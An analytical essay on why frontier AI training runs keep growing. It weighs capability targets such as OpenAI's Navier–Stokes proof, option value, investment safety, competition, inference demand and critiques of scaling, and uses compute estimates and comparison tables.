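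OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the order of events. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28, and its benchmark results were unusually good. On September 1, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The work then went as follows:

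1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier relative of the problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. After about 50 hours they showed that these equations can break down without any outside force, which surprised OpenAI.
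3. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. It moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model, which was still in training.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

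By this account, the model had been in training for four days before anyone chose the Navier–Stokes problem, so OpenAI can't have picked the model's size in order to solve it. OpenAI first tried several problems and concentrated on this one when the Euler result showed what the agents could do, so the target came partly from exploration. Pachocki's essay, which says OpenAI doesn't prioritise mathematics, appeared the day after the agents found the proof.

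OpenAI did choose how to use inference for this problem. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, roughly 130 billion of them while solving Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The real cost of running the internal model is unknown, but OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

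That is a lot for one theorem but probably little compared with training the model. Suppose the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, an invented and rather high figure. By the rule of $2N$ operations per token, writing 300 billion tokens takes

$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 6 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. This is 0.6% of the $10^{26}$ that Epoch AI estimated for Grok-3 in early 2025. The agents also had to read one another's messages and other text, which would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. Still, a company that already has a strong model can take on a famous problem within a few days, without having planned for it when it designed the model.

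Several people disputed the credit. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The dispute matters less for the question of size, since either way OpenAI had the model before it had the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working autonomously but under the direction of OpenAI's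 mathematicians.

### A survey of 4,000 problems

A month later OpenAI did something closer to open exploration. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

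The model therefore made some progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had thousands of agents work together for days and gave them promising ideas. For this larger set, it spread its effort widely and mostly gave the model one instruction per problem. That is a good way to find out what an existing model can do, and it doesn't require knowing beforehand which problems the model will make progress on.

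A company could also use a survey like this to choose targets. It could identify the problems the model nearly solved, then run more inference on them or build reinforcement learning tasks from them. But the survey doesn't show that OpenAI made the model large to solve mathematics problems.

### The Fields medallists' objection

On September 11, three days after OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medallists objected to this use of famous problems. Terence Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields. But they argue that companies' push to solve such problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

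In the past, solving a famous problem was a fairly good proxy. The solver had usually found a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying it and connecting it to the rest of the subject until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists worry that companies rush to announce AI solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. The growing number of statements known to be true or false could then crowd out the work that makes them useful.

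The declaration had over 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objections "will not age well". Nguyen points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, for example by accepting computer-assisted proofs and a classification of certain algebraic structures whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many people, as it has for human work.

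Nguyen's examples show that mathematicians can cope with proofs nobody fully understands at first. The examples don't resolve the complaint about incentives, since a company that wants to demonstrate progress can stop once the proof is correct. OpenAI described its effort as an evaluation of its model and said it published the result to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. This supports the medallists' description of the problem as a benchmark. It also counts against treating the problem as a capability target in the full sense, because a benchmark can be chosen after the model exists.

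### From a goal to a model size

A capability target can influence what a company's researchers work on, as OpenAI's research goals seem to, as well as which tasks go into reinforcement learning and where the company uses inference compute. It can do all this without determining how large the next model is. For a target to explain scaling in the strict sense, someone would have to work out the size of the pretraining run from the target ability.

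In principle, the calculation is simple. A benchmark curve fitted to smaller models gives the training compute $C$ needed for a chosen score. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, $C = 6N \times 20N$, so the size is

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120}}.$$

If a target needed $10^{26}$ operations, this would give a model with about 910 billion parameters, trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

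OpenAI's three posts of September 6 and 8, on research automation, its wider strategy and Navier–Stokes, contain no calculation like this. The GPT-4 report comes close in one respect, since it forecasts a programming score from compute, but OpenAI used the forecast to check its methods and didn't present it as the reason for the model's size. DeepSeek came closer in practice when it moved to larger base models because reinforcement learning on small ones had failed to improve their AIME scores, but it did this by trial and error with models it already had. Other developers may have published such a calculation, and companies could easily have done one in private, so its absence from these documents is only moderate evidence that companies don't work this way.

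It would be hard to calculate how large a model OpenAI needs to reach the goals it has named. There is no agreed score for a "research intern", and if small models never complete a multi-day task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Even with a good test, several model sizes could work, because a company can often reach the same score with a smaller base model by using more reinforcement learning or by running more agents for longer. If researchers keep thousands of agents running all day, inference costs could even favour a smaller model.

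Pachocki says that several research projects had consistently improved with scale, and that around 2017 OpenAI became convinced it needed much more computing power than it had planned. It then organised its research around a few directions that could use that power, believing that this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He describes automated research as "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". In this account, OpenAI committed to scaling years before it set the goal of a research intern, and that goal is partly a way to continue scaling.

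Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on Astra-class models. Within a week, the computing allotted to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise in the allotment for other models made up about 85% of the loss. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, so OpenAI's demand for computing evidently didn't depend on its plans for one particular model.

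Goals may still influence the size of training runs indirectly, by helping to set the total budget. Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the core investment logic behind the whole industry's capital spending. Pachocki says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing important computer systems. Either goal could lead a board to fund a larger training run. But the need for defence depends on what rivals and attackers have, so a developer would have to stay ahead of them, with no set size at which to stop.

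## Why training runs keep growing: the competing explanations

Named goals seem to affect how much developers spend, but rarely how large a model they train. Other explanations for the growth are that large runs are worth paying for because of what they might reveal, that they are a safe use of money, that competition leaves companies little choice but to train them, that chips bought to serve customers make them affordable, and that developers want general ability and think scale provides it. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, some of which can be tested against public data.

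### Paying to find out

A company can have a good reason to pay for a large run even if it can't name the ability it hopes for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of producing an ability worth $20 billion. In billions of dollars, the company's average gain is

$$0.1 \times 20 - 1 = 1.$$

It will probably lose its money, but the run is still worth making, and would be at any chance above one in twenty.

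Economists would say the run has option value, because the company can see the result before deciding whether to spend more. Suppose a $1 billion run has a one-in-ten chance of producing an ability worth $20 billion, and turning that ability into a product costs another $8 billion. A company that had to commit the full $9 billion beforehand would lose $7 billion on average. If it can study the finished model first, it spends the $8 billion only if the ability appears, and gains $0.2 billion on average, since $0.1 \times (20 - 8) - 1 = 0.2$. The exploration-and-compression account has the same structure, and the later spending includes the smaller model.

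The argument's weak point is the assumed one-in-ten chance of success, because nobody knows the real odds. At one in thirty, the original $1 billion run would lose a third of a billion dollars on average. The prize could also shrink if a rival found the same ability a few weeks later. The argument is hard to test because a large enough imagined prize can justify almost any expense. But real failures are usually milder than in the illustration, since a run that reveals nothing new still tends to leave the company with a somewhat better model to sell.

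A company that wants to explore should start with cheap experiments. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu found that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If leading companies experiment mainly to learn which methods work, companies further behind should be able to copy those methods and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12% too, although that figure is probably too low because the total still includes research on those models.

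Small experiments can't always replace large runs, because some methods help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives made-up numbers for the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of $10^{25}$. A company that tested it only at the smaller scale might well drop it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says the same of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and adds that companies need a lot of compute to test whether a method scales well.

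This is a better argument for medium-sized experiments than for ever larger final runs. If the benefit in Davidson's example grew by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, it would already be about 1.8 at $10^{22}$ operations, in a run a thousandth the size of the largest. The company could extrapolate the trend from there, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss. It would need a very large run only if the benefit appeared abruptly.

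Davidson gives another invented example in which the effect is modest over a single year. A company uses $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026, when it also has better methods. With the old methods, it would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale they are still 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the extra compute. Davidson guesses that real companies are roughly like this, and has asked them to publish the data that would settle it.

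### A safe way to spend money

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, thinks businesses like large runs because they carry little risk. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called pretraining "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". In his view, a company that adds data and compute knows it will get something better, while one that tells its researchers to discover something may get nothing.

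Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. He thought the age of scaling was ending because the supply of text is finite and training runs are already so large. He said a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

The claim about risk fits GPT-4, whose loss OpenAI forecast very accurately, but it fits GPT-4.5 less well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values from the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $400 million. The loss improved, yet OpenAI withdrew the model from its API within five months. A large run can therefore reliably lower the loss and still be a disappointing investment.

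Sutskever's doubt about a hundredfold increase is harder to judge. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 21%, according to the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. That would reduce GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code from 0.91 to about 0.72, below the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematics. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hundredfold increase could matter a great deal.

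Sutskever had made similar remarks to Reuters earlier. In response, *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued that it was premature to declare model scaling dead and that industry leaders' changes of mind were a reason not to trust their forecasts. OpenAI's loss has since fallen about seven times faster than it did before 2026, and Raschka thinks the figures support the view that pretraining is not plateauing.

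That counts against Sutskever if he meant that pretraining could bring few further gains, but it would partly support him if the gains came from research. Tenobrus, the METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that greater compute efficiency, rather than more compute, is a very large part of the recent acceleration. Sutskever also expected the new age of research to have "big computers", so a company could follow his advice and still make its runs bigger.

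As companies shift spending to reinforcement learning, where someone has to choose the tasks, the investment becomes less safe in Sutskever's sense. He had heard that every company has teams producing new tasks, and he suspects they take ideas from the benchmarks they want the next release to look good on. If so, many of the targets in this part of training are test scores, which could explain why models do better on tests than at ordinary work.

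### Short leads

Companies may also keep scaling because any lead they gain disappears quickly. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from over 50 benchmarks, for 352 days. The next 17 models to lead, up to June 2026, held the top score for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that either competition has become much fiercer or GPT-4 was an outlier.

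The count exaggerates how often companies overtake each other. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts every difference in score, however small. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch AI's later figures, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0, and the margin of error for each model runs from about 158 to 170.

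Still, open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within about a year. Epoch AI infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. Successful compression therefore adds to the pressure to scale, because once rivals can offer last year's abilities cheaply, a company has to offer something new to charge a high price.

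More compute is probably the most dependable way for a company to compete on capability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs (distillation). Distillation might reduce the compute it needs several-fold, but the article concludes that all three together would probably not close a tenfold gap. It also notes that companies may have different goals, since some Chinese developers could be trying to offer the best value instead of the most capable model.

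Competition doesn't always make training runs larger. Epoch AI thinks strong market pressure is one reason GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would have needed more time to scale up reinforcement learning to the size of GPT-4.5's run. A company in a hurry may prefer a smaller model that is ready now, so competition is a much clearer reason to expect frequent releases than large models.

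The fear of falling behind is easier to see in how companies buy computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a New York Times conference that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that Anthropic's own caution was likely to hurt it, because it had underestimated how fast demand would grow. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent one whole xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that was more than Anthropic had spent on all its computing in 2025.

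### Chips for users, experiments and training

Anthropic's customers probably explain that deal better than the size of its next model does. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it needed chips to serve them. The most detailed public estimate of how a leading company divides its computing is the one that Epoch AI made for OpenAI in 2024:

| Use | Spending | Share |
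|---|---|---|
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |

Epoch AI based its figures on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for that year's last quarter. They also depend on a guess that OpenAI was spreading its research bill over two years, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But even a large error would leave final runs as a small part of the total, so huge data centres are weak evidence that training runs are equally large.

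The data centres are huge. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion expected in January. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. If spending then grew by the 70% a year that Epoch AI reports, it was roughly $425 billion in 2025. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts the 2026 figure at nearly three times the 2024 level.

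Most of this money doesn't go to the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half. The rest ran systems such as smaller companies' models and the software that chooses posts and ads on social media.

Demand for computing power has grown faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes this to a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

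Serving more users is a reason to buy chips, but it also makes a smaller model more attractive, as with GPT-4o. Demand can still lead to larger training runs by raising the computing budget. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If final runs still took 7% of the budget, they would cost about $3.5 billion, several times more than in 2024, even if nobody had decided that the next model needed to be bigger. But final runs don't have to grow with the rest of the budget. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while its main model of 2025 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

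Investors may be pushing companies to scale, but lately they have also discouraged heavy spending. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

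Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found both strong demand for AI and "monstrous" spending in the October results. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48%, yet Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after reporting its results, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Alphabet reaffirmed its plan to spend up to $205 billion, but it did so before its market value fell, so this doesn't show how the company will respond to unhappy shareholders.

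### General ability as the goal

Some developers want general ability for its own sake and think a model that predicts text better will have more of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki calls progress in training better predictors key to understanding how AI advances. People can put almost any task into words, so on this view getting better at predicting text should make a model better at many tasks.

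Few people held this view in 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that GPT-3 met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", because it was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better on benchmarks. Those who had believed in scale later seemed to be right, which probably strengthened the belief and attracted more funding.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is one of the best-known critics of scaling. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she examined rules that treat models differently above a certain amount of training compute, and asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Many abilities improve irregularly with scale, and researchers often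 fit scaling curves to too few models to support a forecast. Much recent progress has also come from techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, having a model write out its reasoning, and letting it look things up.

Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models now outperform much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives two of her examples: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

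These comparisons show that parameters are a poor measure of ability, but they don't show that scale has stopped helping. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the $6ND$ rule the 8-billion-parameter version, though small, took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, more than twice as many as GPT-3. The comparisons also set newer methods against older ones, and a company can apply the newer methods to a larger model too. Hooker's point about forecasting is stronger. She calls talk of emergent properties an admission that scaling laws don't predict what is coming, which is hard to dispute for abilities that smaller models lack.

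Dubach also cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who sees diminishing returns in the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 because people needed careful measurement to notice the improvement. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 is a poor test of what a much larger run would have done.

Toby Ord accepts that scaling works and questions its price. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay from January 2025 on the website of the research organisation Forethought, he defines a model's accuracy $a$ as one divided by its loss. Because the loss falls as the 0.050 power of compute, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy:

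$$C \propto a^{20}.$$

Each 10% gain in accuracy multiplies the compute needed by 6.7. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Computer scientists rarely call a method efficient if its compute requirements grow like this, and Ord thinks better algorithms don't change the basic pattern. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given accuracy about threefold a year, but each further 10% gain still multiplied it by 6.7.

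Methods that work better at scale would be an exception. In Davidson's invented example, the benefit grows from 1.1 to 4 as compute rises by a factor of 100,000, so it scales as roughly the 0.11 power of compute. The loss would then fall as about the 0.056 power of compute instead of the 0.050 power, and the 20 in Ord's formula would become 18. Halving the loss would still take about 260,000 times the compute, down from a million.

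Ord's own answer to the paradox is more persuasive. Early runs were so cheap that companies could afford to spend thousands of times more, and a model's value may rise much faster than its accuracy. A small improvement can be very valuable if it makes a model reliable enough to do somebody's job. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter, while its computing costs grow about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt existing models, so this comparison doesn't measure the return on a larger run, but it does show why investors might accept Ord's formula and still pay for one.

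The room to grow is limited, however. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Without that acceleration, companies could no longer act on the belief in general ability at the present pace, even if it is correct.

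Running models for longer could hit a similar limit. If recent gains came mostly from spending more on inference for each task, further gains might soon become too expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A commenter on the post suggests that the worry would be justified if the cost of running models on a standard set of tasks were doubling faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

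### Telling the explanations apart

A single training run can offer both safety and option value, although they seem like opposite reasons to scale. The predictable fall in loss helps persuade investors, and any new abilities are a bonus that may be worth more. Belief in general ability supports both arguments because it gives people a reason to expect that a lower loss will be useful for something.

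Competition and customer demand explain the growth in data centres well, but they explain the size of a particular model only if there is also reason to think a larger one would win more customers. Both can push a company towards a smaller model that it can release sooner or serve more cheaply, even while they raise its total spending.

OpenAI's proposal for common limits on loss is some evidence that competition matters. A company that scaled only out of curiosity, or only because its customers wanted more, would have less reason to make stopping depend on its rivals. Other events would separate the explanations more clearly:

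| Event | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Rivals credibly agree to stop at the same loss | If companies stop willingly, competition was a large part of the reason. If they keep looking for ways around the limit, they want the ability itself. |
| Customer demand falls and chips stand idle | If demand was the cause, training budgets shrink too. If exploration was, companies use some of the idle chips for larger runs. |
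| Developers learn to forecast new abilities from small models | Exploratory runs lose much of their value, so companies that were exploring train fewer very large models. |
| A very large run misses its forecast loss | Investors who saw scaling as safe withdraw quickly. A company that saw it as a gamble is more likely to try again. |
| Narrow models match general ones at the most profitable work | Companies that scaled to make money specialise. Companies that want general ability keep training on everything. |

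Better records of spending would help distinguish between these explanations. A company that explores should have more large models that it trained, studied and never sold than a company that scales for its customers. But companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 66% in OpenAI's 2024 budget paid for unreleased models.
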